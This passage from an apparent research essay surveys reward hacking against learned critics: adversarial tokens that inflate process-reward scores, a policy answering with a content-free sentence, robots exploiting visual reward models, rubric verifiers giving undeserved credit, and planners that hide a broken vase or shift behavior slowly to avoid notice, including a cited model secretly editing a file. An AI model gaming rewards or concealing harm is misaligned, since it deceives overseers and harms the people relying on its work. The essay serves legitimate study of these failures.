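where *x* describes the plan as a list of numbers, *f̂* is the critic and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot's motion consists of 10,000 numbers, and each affects the score with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Changing every number by 0.1 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.1, and the best of 1,000 such attempts gains about 0.32. Changing every number by the same 0.1 in the direction of the gradient gains 10. If the weights are mostly error, so is the gain.

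Engineers encounter this problem in *offline model-based optimization*, where they design proteins, materials or robot bodies using only data from past experiments. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "objective hacking" for an optimizer's exploitation of the model's inaccuracies in regions without training data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains that valid designs often occupy a thin slice of a space with many dimensions, so a search that follows the model's overestimates easily leaves it. One task in that paper was to choose the 60 numbers that describe a robot's body, given 25,009 past designs. The best of the 128 designs that gradient ascent proposed had a true score of 0.293, compared with 0.565 for the best design in the training data.

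Gradient ascent did beat the best training design on five of their seven tasks. But for three of the five, the "true" score came from another trained model, and on a fourth the results varied widely between runs. On the fifth, designing eight-letter DNA sequences, gradient ascent scored 0.977 and the best training example scored 0.439. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, so the search probably could not get far from the data. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports good results from gradient ascent, though its authors had expected it to fail, and does not settle why it worked.

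Gradient-based planning with a world model carries the same risk. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the search drives the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, and even small errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. A low average error doesn't rule this out. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review proofs that some functions are easy to learn on average and easy to optimize once known, yet no algorithm can reliably find a good optimum from a practical number of random samples. But they also prove that, for several standard search methods on well-behaved problems, the critic only needs to be accurate at the points the search visits.

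Policy training, like sampling, can work with the critic's scores alone. It is especially risky because the finished policy applies what worked in training to every new situation. If training finds an exploit, even after thousands of attempts, the policy can repeat it without further search. In *World Models*, a well-known early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, used the recordings to train a network to imitate the game, and then trained the controller entirely inside the imitation.

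In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imitated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. A setting called temperature controls how random the imitation is, and the researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

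| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

The two controllers with the highest scores in the imitation did no better in the real game than random play. Exploitation explains only part of this. At a temperature of 0.10, the imitated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so almost any controller got a nearly perfect score and learned nothing from training. At higher temperatures, the monsters fired again and the remaining tricks were harder to find. The controller with the best real score had a mediocre score in the imitation. At 1.30, the imitation was so difficult that the controller learned less.

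### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, typically to a math problem. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models under increasing optimization pressure. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. Their score after the last step serves as the score for the whole solution. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, is meant to detect the first mistake, so the lowest step score serves as the solution's score.

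At the lowest level, the researchers edited existing solutions without any optimization and measured how much the scores of the two larger models changed. Rephrasing, reordering, or changing the wordiness of a solution lowered the average score by at most 0.04. Inserting a false assumption should have lowered it a lot. The Qwen score fell by 0.78 on average, although many of the corrupted solutions kept high scores, and the Skywork score fell by only 0.15. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are unclear. In the main text, Skywork penalizes the mismatch heavily and Qwen mostly fails to detect it, but the averages in the appendix show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

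For the next level, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for up to 100 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimized the tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition. The table gives the average scores with 100 tokens.

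| Model | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

For the smallest model, the exploit worked almost as well on problems that weren't used to find it. It gained little against the larger Skywork model, and the search found no exploit for Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because the lowest step score determines Qwen's overall score, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls.

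At the highest level, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had begun to answer every problem with the same introductory sentence, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

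The critic that had best resisted the gradient search failed most completely under policy training. This is probably because the gradient search could only add text to a flawed solution, which left the mistakes in, while the policy could leave the solution out. A critic's resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They had the trained model solve the 2025 problems, rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored them again:

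| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The other 57% could come from other errors in the critic rather than better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. That earlier test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a critic's scores can seem unaffected by style until a policy has trained against it.

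Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, and such a small language model might have learned little about AIME problems from any reward. The low accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence for their claim, which depends on how much the reward rose while accuracy stayed low.

### Rising success and the wrong drawer

In the experiments so far, checking the real results would have revealed the problem, but *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which real success rises along with the exploit. It studied visual reward models, which score a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. One of these, Robometer, uses eight images to estimate the probability that the robot has succeeded.

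In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot pulled the upper drawer further open and did not complete the task, the researchers counted the attempt as a *wrong-object failure*. In most other failures, the robot made little progress. The researchers determined each outcome from the simulator's records, which Robometer does not receive as input.

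The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts, followed by a test on 512 more. Five runs used Robometer's score as the reward, three used another visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, and five used the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
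|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer raised the success rate from about 17% to 27%, so anyone watching only that rate would have kept training. Testing the reward model beforehand would not have helped much either. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which was a respectable 0.85 for Robometer. For wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.54, barely better than chance. These were only 17% of all failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

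The formula for policy training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each behavior by e^(r/β), so an outcome initially becomes more common if it scores above the policy's average. On the starting policy's attempts, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its type, the formula at β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the other failures. The actual figures after training were 27% and 25%. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even though Robometer scores them slightly below successes, because it scores them well above the other failures.

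Stronger optimization can turn this into a loss. In a more restricted setup, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing different motions. With one training method, it concentrated on the patterns that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures became dominant, and the success rate fell in both runs. Gao and colleagues found the same effect with language models.

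Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so a wrong stack replaced a correct one and their scores could be compared directly. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position, so the researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when a similar-looking decoy stood there. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero in the other two. Across both tasks, the rule was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions beforehand.

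They then tested the cause by changing the images Robometer scored. After each attempt, they reset any objects the instruction did not mention to their starting positions in the simulator and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. An open upper drawer now added nothing to the score. Training on this score raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, much like training on the simulator's record.

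The problem also appeared on a physical robot running policies trained in simulation. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The interval for the difference between the two trained groups is wide, from about 4 to 25 points. The work covers only two tasks, and the drawer policies still failed most of the time after training. The results are strong evidence about how this kind of failure grows, but weaker evidence about how common it is.

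### What a surprise predictor might overrate

None of these experiments involved a surprise predictor, so what follows is inference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what they take advantage of: surface features that usually accompany good work, shortcuts the critic can't distinguish from real work, the biases of a particular judge, or the tests, logs and cameras that supply the critic's information. Surface features are the most obvious risk for a surprise predictor, because it learns from examples what sensible behavior usually looks like.

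Planners may exploit a critic's response to familiar openings and conventional order, as in the earlier examples of the announcement before a harmful action and the turn signal before a dangerous lane change. Familiar openings can also mislead critics of text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many language models accepted generic openings with no content as correct answers, although the newest models tested accepted them far less often.

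Plan length could also affect the score, in a direction that depends on how the predictor combines its scores for individual steps. The rover that drove back and forth had an explicability of 0.75 because one of its four actions made no sense. Adding six ordinary actions would raise that to 0.90, even with the odd action still in the plan. A score based on the worst step favors short plans instead. Suppose the predictor wrongly flags 5% of ordinary steps, independently of one another. A plan of ten ordinary steps then has a 60% chance of having none flagged, and a plan of three has an 86% chance, regardless of what the plans accomplish. The Qwen result suggests that a planner could do best on such a score by leaving out the difficult part of the task.

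The drawer experiment points to a less superficial error, in which the robot does a familiar thing to the wrong object. Throwing the main breaker is much like flipping a light switch, and the example predictor gave it a plausibility of 0.90. Suppose the robot, which has trouble moving around, starts out breaking the bulbs 70% of the time and choosing each of the other three plans 10% of the time. Training it on predicted plausibility with β = 0.2 cuts bulb-breaking to 3% but raises use of the breaker to 26%. If people would rate the breaker at 0.30 and agree with the predictor about everything else, average real plausibility rises from 0.26 to 0.76, even though the robot shuts off the freezer more than twice as often.

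Researchers could look for surface effects with a version of the rephrasing test. They would take the plans a planner selects, remove the familiar opening or reorder steps where this doesn't affect the result, and score the plans again. The scores would be harder to interpret than in mathematics, where wording doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. A driver who signals first really does surprise people less, so part of any drop in predicted plausibility could reflect a drop in real plausibility. Researchers would need people to rate both versions to separate real changes from surface effects.

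## Whether predicted plausibility keeps matching what people think

The most direct way to test a surprise predictor as a whole is to ask people about the plans that a planner has chosen. The predictor is *tracking* people's judgment if its predicted plausibility still matches how plausible people find the behavior that the planner selects.

To test whether predicted plausibility keeps matching human ratings under optimization, researchers could first ask people to rate a random sample of the generator's plans and estimate the average human rating at each predicted score. The planner would then solve a set of problems at several levels of optimization pressure, for example by picking the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. New people would rate the winning plans without knowing which level each one came from, and the researchers would compare these ratings with the estimates for the same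 predicted scores.

The random sample is needed to allow for the optimizer's curse, which occurs even without exploitation. Suppose that predicted and real plausibility are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the average plan. The plan with the highest predicted plausibility among 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates should then have an average real plausibility of 1.39, 2.26 and 2.92, respectively. If people's ratings are instead 1.4, 2.3 and 1.5, predicted plausibility has stopped matching them somewhere between 100 and 1,000 candidates. A small shortfall at 1,000 candidates would be weaker evidence, because a random sample contains few plans with such high scores and the estimate there is an extrapolation.

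If ratings at each level have a standard deviation of 1, researchers need about 175 rated plans per level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between the average ratings at two levels.

### Accuracy among the highest-scoring plans

Researchers usually report a critic's accuracy over a wide range of behavior, but a planner that searches hard only has to choose among plans that all score well. For jointly normal scores, the correlation within such a group is

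$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\, s}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 s^2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation over all plans and *s* is the standard deviation of the predicted scores within the group, as a fraction of their standard deviation over all plans.

| Plans | *s* | Correlation if ρ = 0.9 | Correlation if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Top 10% by predicted score | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
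| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Predicted plausibility correlates less with real plausibility among the plans a predictor scores highest. Those scores are close together, but real plausibility varies around them as much as it does for other plans. A predictor with a correlation of 0.9 ranks two random plans correctly about 86% of the time, but ranks two plans from its own top 1% correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

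None of this involves exploitation, and the planner still benefits from the predictor. Plans in the top 1% average 2.4 standard deviations higher in real plausibility than a random plan. So a low correlation among the chosen plans does not show that the predictor has stopped tracking real plausibility, and a test should use their average rating instead.

The narrow range of predicted scores among the top plans makes exploitation easier. Suppose that having the robot carry a toolbox adds 0.3 to the predicted score and nothing to real plausibility. That error is minor over all plans, but within the top 1% it is about one standard deviation of the predicted score, so carrying a toolbox would strongly influence which plan is chosen.

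### Language models in the observer's place

Instead of training a predictor, a robot's designers could ask a language model how an observer would see a plan. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with GPT-4 as of September 2023. They wrote 20 situations, covering four qualities of behavior in each of five settings. The qualities were explicability, legibility, predictability and obfuscation (hiding which goal the robot is pursuing). In one situation, a rover goes around obstacles that block the shortest path. The observer expects it to take that path and doesn't know about the obstacles. GPT-4 is asked whether the observer would find the plan explicable.

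One hundred people, 20 for each setting, responded to the same situations. GPT-4's answers were closer to theirs than to the researchers' answer key. This finding rests on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. Two sets of answers can pass the test and still disagree about individual situations, and with only 20 situations it can easily miss a moderate difference.

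People often disagreed with the expert's answer key. Only 44% of their answers about explicability, the quality closest to what a surprise predictor estimates, matched the key, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. For the other three qualities, 75% to 83% of answers matched. If the goal is to predict what people think, researchers should score a stand-in for human judgment against people's actual answers rather than an expert's view of what they ought to answer.

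Verma and colleagues then changed the prompts. Adding an irrelevant statement about a label on the robot lowered GPT-4's accuracy for all four qualities. In another version, they added that the observer could not see the robot and allowed "can't say" as an answer, which was now correct. GPT-4 answered correctly in only one of 20 cases. In a video version of one situation, with the robot blurred beyond recognition, 15 of 20 people correctly chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images got the question wrong, even though its response included a statement that it could not see the robot acting.

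The 75% and one in 20 figures are not directly comparable. People watched a single blurred video, whereas GPT-4 read 20 texts that described the robot's plan in full, addressed the reader as the observer, and also stated that the observer could not see it. This confusing setup may explain some of GPT-4's failures. Even so, GPT-4 mostly ignored a plain statement about what the observer knew. That is a serious weakness for this use, because much of the difference between a sensible plan and a baffling one depends on the observer's knowledge, as with the heavy block in the tower study.

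The failure is now mainly of historical interest, because later models handle such changes better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and other models that reason before answering. The researchers wrote new versions of tasks that earlier models had failed, since the published versions might have been in the training data. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in wording and to altered tasks. The researchers think these models find the right solution more reliably, without having acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

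*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes harder tests, in which models had to plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. The differences it reports imply that, on the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Two Claude Haiku models almost never succeeded. So the best models of 2025 could do better than people at this, but results varied widely between models. A planner with this ability could also use it to make a plan look sensible, by working out what would make a person believe that it is.

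Good results on such tests don't guarantee good judgment inside a planner. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models match people on static tests of reasoning about minds, but that the link between how they represent beliefs and how they plan actions is brittle and often needs explicit prompting. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER, a model specialized for robots, on recorded interactions between people and robots. Gemini Robotics-ER was better than the older, general-purpose GPT-4o-mini at detecting errors and competence, but worse at detailed judgments of social attributes. Adding an image helped with one task and hurt with the other.

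None of these successors repeated the 20 robot situations or had a planner search for plans that the model would approve. Their results cover only ordinary cases, on which accuracy has clearly improved since 2023.

### Robot behavior that people rated after a search

A study of robot guides came closer to testing whether predictions keep matching people's judgments. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) used 2,964 eight-second clips from sessions in which 60 people followed a robot through a virtual-reality warehouse and rated how competent it seemed. They trained a model to predict whether the competence rating was high or low from a few variables, such as whether the robot turns toward its goal and how its distance from the goal changes. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78.

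When the model predicted low competence, a search changed one variable at a time, in single steps, until it found the nearest behavior that the model predicted people would rate highly. The researchers excluded behaviors that rarely occurred in the data. In an online study, people rated the robot's behavior on a five-point scale, and the changes raised the perceived competence of poorly rated behavior by 83%. A rise from 2.0 to about 3.7, for example, would be an 83% increase.

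At one level of search pressure, people therefore agreed with the critic about the behavior the search found. The search also stopped once a behavior was good enough, so the critic served as a filter. The same data include people's ratings of how *surprising* the robot was, which Diehl and colleagues left out because surprise can be good or bad depending on context. Those ratings would suit a direct experiment on surprise predictors.

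### Choosing the least surprising video

Generated video offers a larger test of search against predicted surprise, although the critic, V-JEPA 2, is not strictly a surprise predictor. V-JEPA 2 is a network from Meta that learned to predict embeddings, or numerical summaries, of hidden parts of videos rather than their individual pixels. Its training included no human judgments of surprise, so its prediction error is an indirect proxy for whether people would find a video physically plausible.

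Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, used this error to improve generated videos. They slide a window along the video. At each position *k*, V-JEPA 2 sees the first part of the window and predicts the embedding of the rest, *ẑ_k*. The researchers compare this with the embedding of what the generator produced, *z_k*, and average over all *K* positions:

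$$\text{surprise} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \big(1 - \cos(\hat{z}_k, z_k)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so a perfectly predicted video has a surprise of zero. The system can produce several videos and keep the least surprising one. It can also use the gradient of the score to steer a video toward lower surprise during generation, which the researchers call guidance.

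The PhysicsIQ benchmark compares generated videos with footage of what really happened, so its scores don't depend on people's opinions or on another learned critic. For the generator MAGI-1, starting from a single image, keeping the least surprising of 16 videos raised the score from 29.8 to 36.6. Selecting with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL instead raised it by only 0.4, and selecting with the older Qwen2.5-VL lowered it to 25.0, which is worse than picking a video at random.

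More search kept helping, with diminishing returns. For a second generator, vLDM, the score was 27.8 with one candidate, 31.9 with four, 32.3 with eight and 32.9 with 16. But choosing the best of 16 shifts the generator's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats, so these experiments cover only weak selection.

Five people also compared videos made using both selection and guidance with ordinary videos from the same generator. The table shows how often they preferred the optimized video, excluding ties. In VideoPhy, a second benchmark, the generators work from text alone.

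| Benchmark and generator | Physical plausibility | Visual quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicsIQ, vLDM | 53.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| PhysicsIQ, MAGI-1 | 54.9% | 52.9% | 55.7% |
| VideoPhy, vLDM | 56.2% | 52.6% | 49.0% |
| VideoPhy, MAGI-1 | 59.3% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

People preferred the physics of the optimized videos in all four comparisons, so the proxy did track human judgment to some extent, but the preferences are small. The researchers report 198 annotations for each generator on PhysicsIQ, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so either of the first two results could be chance. They also report figures that count each tie as half a win. This should bring the figures closer to 50% than those in the table, but they are farther from it, up to 69.6%, so the researchers must have combined the judgments differently in the two calculations.

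Human raters and a model used as a judge disagreed about the side effects. In a vision-language model's ratings on VideoPhy, the share of MAGI-1 videos that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%, but people noticed practically no difference on a subset of 100 videos. A real drop is plausible because V-JEPA 2 never receives the prompt. If someone asks for an unusual event, the least surprising of 16 videos may be the one that leaves it out.

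### What the prediction error responds to

Latent prediction error can be badly wrong about simple physics, so it is not obvious why selecting on it works. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) made simulated videos of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. At the height of the platform, the ball either stops or keeps falling. It should stop if there is a platform and keep falling if there is an opening, and the other two outcomes are physically impossible.

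On average over 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the ball stopped than when it passed through, both over the opening and on the solid platform. On the platform, this meant that a normal landing produced a higher error than the ball passing through solid material. The researchers set an error threshold on separate scenes and used it to classify the videos as possible or impossible. This classified 80.7% of the videos correctly over the opening but 27.1% on the platform. It wrongly labeled about 69% of the possible videos as impossible, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform.

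These results are compatible with the gains on PhysicsIQ. Among 16 videos of the same scene, the most surprising may often be those in which objects flicker, deform or vanish, and the error can be used to detect these even if the model hasn't learned that objects are solid. Best-of-16 can exploit the platform mistake only if one of the 16 videos shows a ball passing through a floor.

Hristov and colleagues also found that the error depends on a video's appearance. In another set of videos, shifting the colors or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered the error slightly, although the physics had not changed. A generator trained to minimize surprise might therefore learn to make darker videos.

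Researchers who have trained generators on this kind of reward worry more about stillness, since a static video is easy to predict. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that a reward based on V-JEPA predictions tends to favor static, high-quality video, and adds a penalty to counteract this. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) found the same bias in existing reward models for video editing, which ranked versions with suppressed motion higher in 76% to 98% of cases. Hristov and colleagues, by contrast, found that replacing a clip with one repeated frame usually raised V-JEPA 2's error. They used a version of the score in which the network processes the whole clip before making its predictions, so freezing a video may lower one version of the score and raise another.

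Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysForce*, trained a generator that shows how objects respond to a push or to wind, with V-JEPA's prediction error as the penalty. To prevent exploits, they rejected videos with too little or too much motion, unstable frames or poor image quality, and focused the penalty on the parts of the picture where something should happen. They measured how well the motion matched the direction of the force (1 is a perfect match) and how strong the motion was:

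| Version | Match with force | Strength of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on surprise | 0.625 | 2.06 |
| Trained without rejecting videos | 0.621 | 2.21 |
| Trained without focusing on the relevant region | 0.592 | 1.54 |
| Trained with both | 0.782 | 2.49 |

Without the rejection step, training on surprise did not improve direction, though the videos did not become static. Motion weakened when the penalty covered the whole picture, which fits the idea that a still background can dominate the score. Training lasted only 55 updates, and longer training might have produced clearer exploits.

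Xu and colleagues also had 150 people rate the finished system against three others on 40 scenes. It beat the best competitor by 1.02 points out of five on physical consistency. But the generator also had a new way of representing forces and other changes, and people did not rate any of the partial versions in the table, so their ratings show that the whole system worked well but not how much the surprise reward contributed.

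### Training judged by a panel of models

Most research on heavier optimization uses models as judges, as Gao and colleagues did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer medical and scientific questions. Each question has a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

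The researchers trained the same starting model with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also judged the answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated how many of the criteria that the verifier had begun to credit were rejected by all three judges.

With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Larger starting models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, showed the same growth on medical questions. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the reward and the panel's score rose together.

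The weak verifier typically erred by accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer only implied, or accepting the right topic without the right claim. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Even with the strong verifier, training against the rubric made the medical model worse in other ways. Judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of questions, but the same kinds of judge preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without a rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

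Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not train on rubrics with a different balance. Still, the result distinguishes tracking failures where the verifier misapplies the criteria from those where it applies them correctly but the criteria leave out much of what people care about.

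**How far the panel can stand in for people.** The researchers compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 labels in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passed and failed criteria, on a scale up to 100:

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

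On ordinary answers, the weak verifier's agreement with experts was only four to six points lower than the panel's. Under training, however, the two differed greatly in how often they gave undeserved credit. This is probably the clearest example so far of how poorly a model's accuracy on ordinary behavior predicts whether it will keep matching people's judgments under training.

The experts had labeled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the models trained against a verifier, so the panel may also be less reliable on the trained models' answers, where the researchers needed it most. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could share weaknesses with the verifiers, in which case the true rate of undeserved credit would be higher than they report.

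Other research suggests this concern is realistic. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that reason before answering learned to produce text that also fooled the gold judge, the model meant to reveal such exploits. The trained models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

The review also describes experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge to see whether training would exploit them. Training exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A test that stopped after 60 steps would have found no exploitation. This is a good reason to test whether predicted plausibility matches human judgment at several levels of optimization pressure, including the highest the planner will use in practice.

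### What the successful cases share

People confirmed that search had improved behavior in the study of robot guides and in most of the user studies of explicable plans, and they mildly preferred the selected videos. In these cases, the planner could not move far from behavior that the critic judged reasonably well. Diehl and colleagues excluded rare behavior. Yuan and colleagues chose among at most 16 videos from a generator trained on real footage, and guidance by itself barely changed the PhysicsIQ scores. The explicable planners worked in small worlds with few possible actions.

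The strong verifier is a different kind of success, because training against it lasted for hundreds of steps. Its advantage was accuracy. Before training, it agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, compared with 83% and 76% for the weak verifier in the two fields. But only models confirmed that the reward was accurate, and only when they used the same rubric.

Researchers have used human judges to check the results of light search and models to check the results of heavy training. Of the experiments described so far, only Dragan and Srinivasa's, which used a hand-written observer model, had people judge behavior at more than two levels of optimization pressure.

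## Behavior that surprises nobody and is still wrong

Suppose a surprise predictor always predicts exactly how surprised people would be to see the robot carry out a plan, however hard the planner searched for that plan. The planner then has no prediction errors to exploit.

One can then argue from two premises that low surprise is a good target. The first is that the people watching notice when a plan does something wrong. The second is that noticing it surprises them, because they expected the robot to behave well. If both premises hold, a plan that surprises nobody does nothing wrong. Both do hold in many ordinary cases, such as the broken bulbs.

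Premises that usually hold can be enough when plans are picked at random, but not when a planner looks for the lowest cost. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate plans are harmful, that people notice 95% of the harmful ones, and that 95% of those surprise them. About 90 harmful plans then cause surprise and about 10 do not. If none of the 900 harmless plans surprise anyone, only about 1% of the unsurprising plans are harmful, so picking one of these at random would usually be safe. But planners usually minimize cost, and skipping a precaution often saves effort. If the 10 harmful plans that surprise nobody have a lower cost than the 900 harmless ones, the planner will pick one of the 10 every time. A better predictor of surprise would not help, because the planner is exploiting the observer's blind spots rather than the predictor's errors.

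### Hidden harm and slow change

People aren't surprised by things they don't notice. Suppose a robot has to cross a living room before its owner comes home. The direct route knocks over a vase that the owner rarely looks at, and the detour makes the robot a little late. The plausibility of each route is how sensible everything looks to the owner that evening.

| Plan | Cost | Plausibility | Cost + 10 × (1 − plausibility) |
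|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase, leave the pieces | 1 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| Break the vase, hide the pieces | 3 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| Go around the vase | 4 | 0.97 | 4.3 |

The robot breaks the vase and hides the pieces. Without the surprise term, it would have left the pieces where the owner could find them, so the term has only added the concealment. Giving surprise more weight doesn't help, because the plan that hides the pieces is also the most plausible of the three. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a similar case in which a language model answers a user's question and, unobserved, changes a file so that the answer appears true. The user gives it a high reward, and training reinforces the behavior.

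A designer could have the predictor count later surprise, when the owner looks for the vase. This would deter harm that people are sure to discover, but it would also make thorough concealment more valuable. It would not deter harm that nobody ever traces to the robot.

People may miss a slow change even when it happens in plain view. Suppose a warehouse robot passes workers at a distance of 100 cm, and they expect each day's distance to be normally distributed around the previous day's, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A change of δ cm then has a residual information of δ²/(2 × 5²) nats. A sudden move to 50 cm scores 50 nats. If the robot comes half a centimeter closer each day, each day scores 0.005 nats, and all 100 days together score 0.5, which is less than the 0.69 for lowering the blinds in the earlier example. Dividing a change into *n* equal steps divides the total surprise by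 *n*, so a planner can make almost any change while barely surprising observers like these if it takes enough steps.

The result depends on how quickly expectations adapt. If the workers' expectation closes only a tenth of the gap each day, the robot ends up about 5 cm closer than they expect, which scores 0.5 nats a day. Over the 100 days, that adds up to about 43 nats, although no single day stands out. The sudden move totals about 263 nats, because it keeps surprising these workers for days. The slow approach therefore still scores much lower than the sudden move, but its total is no longer close to zero. Workers who compared the hundredth day with the first would presumably object at once.

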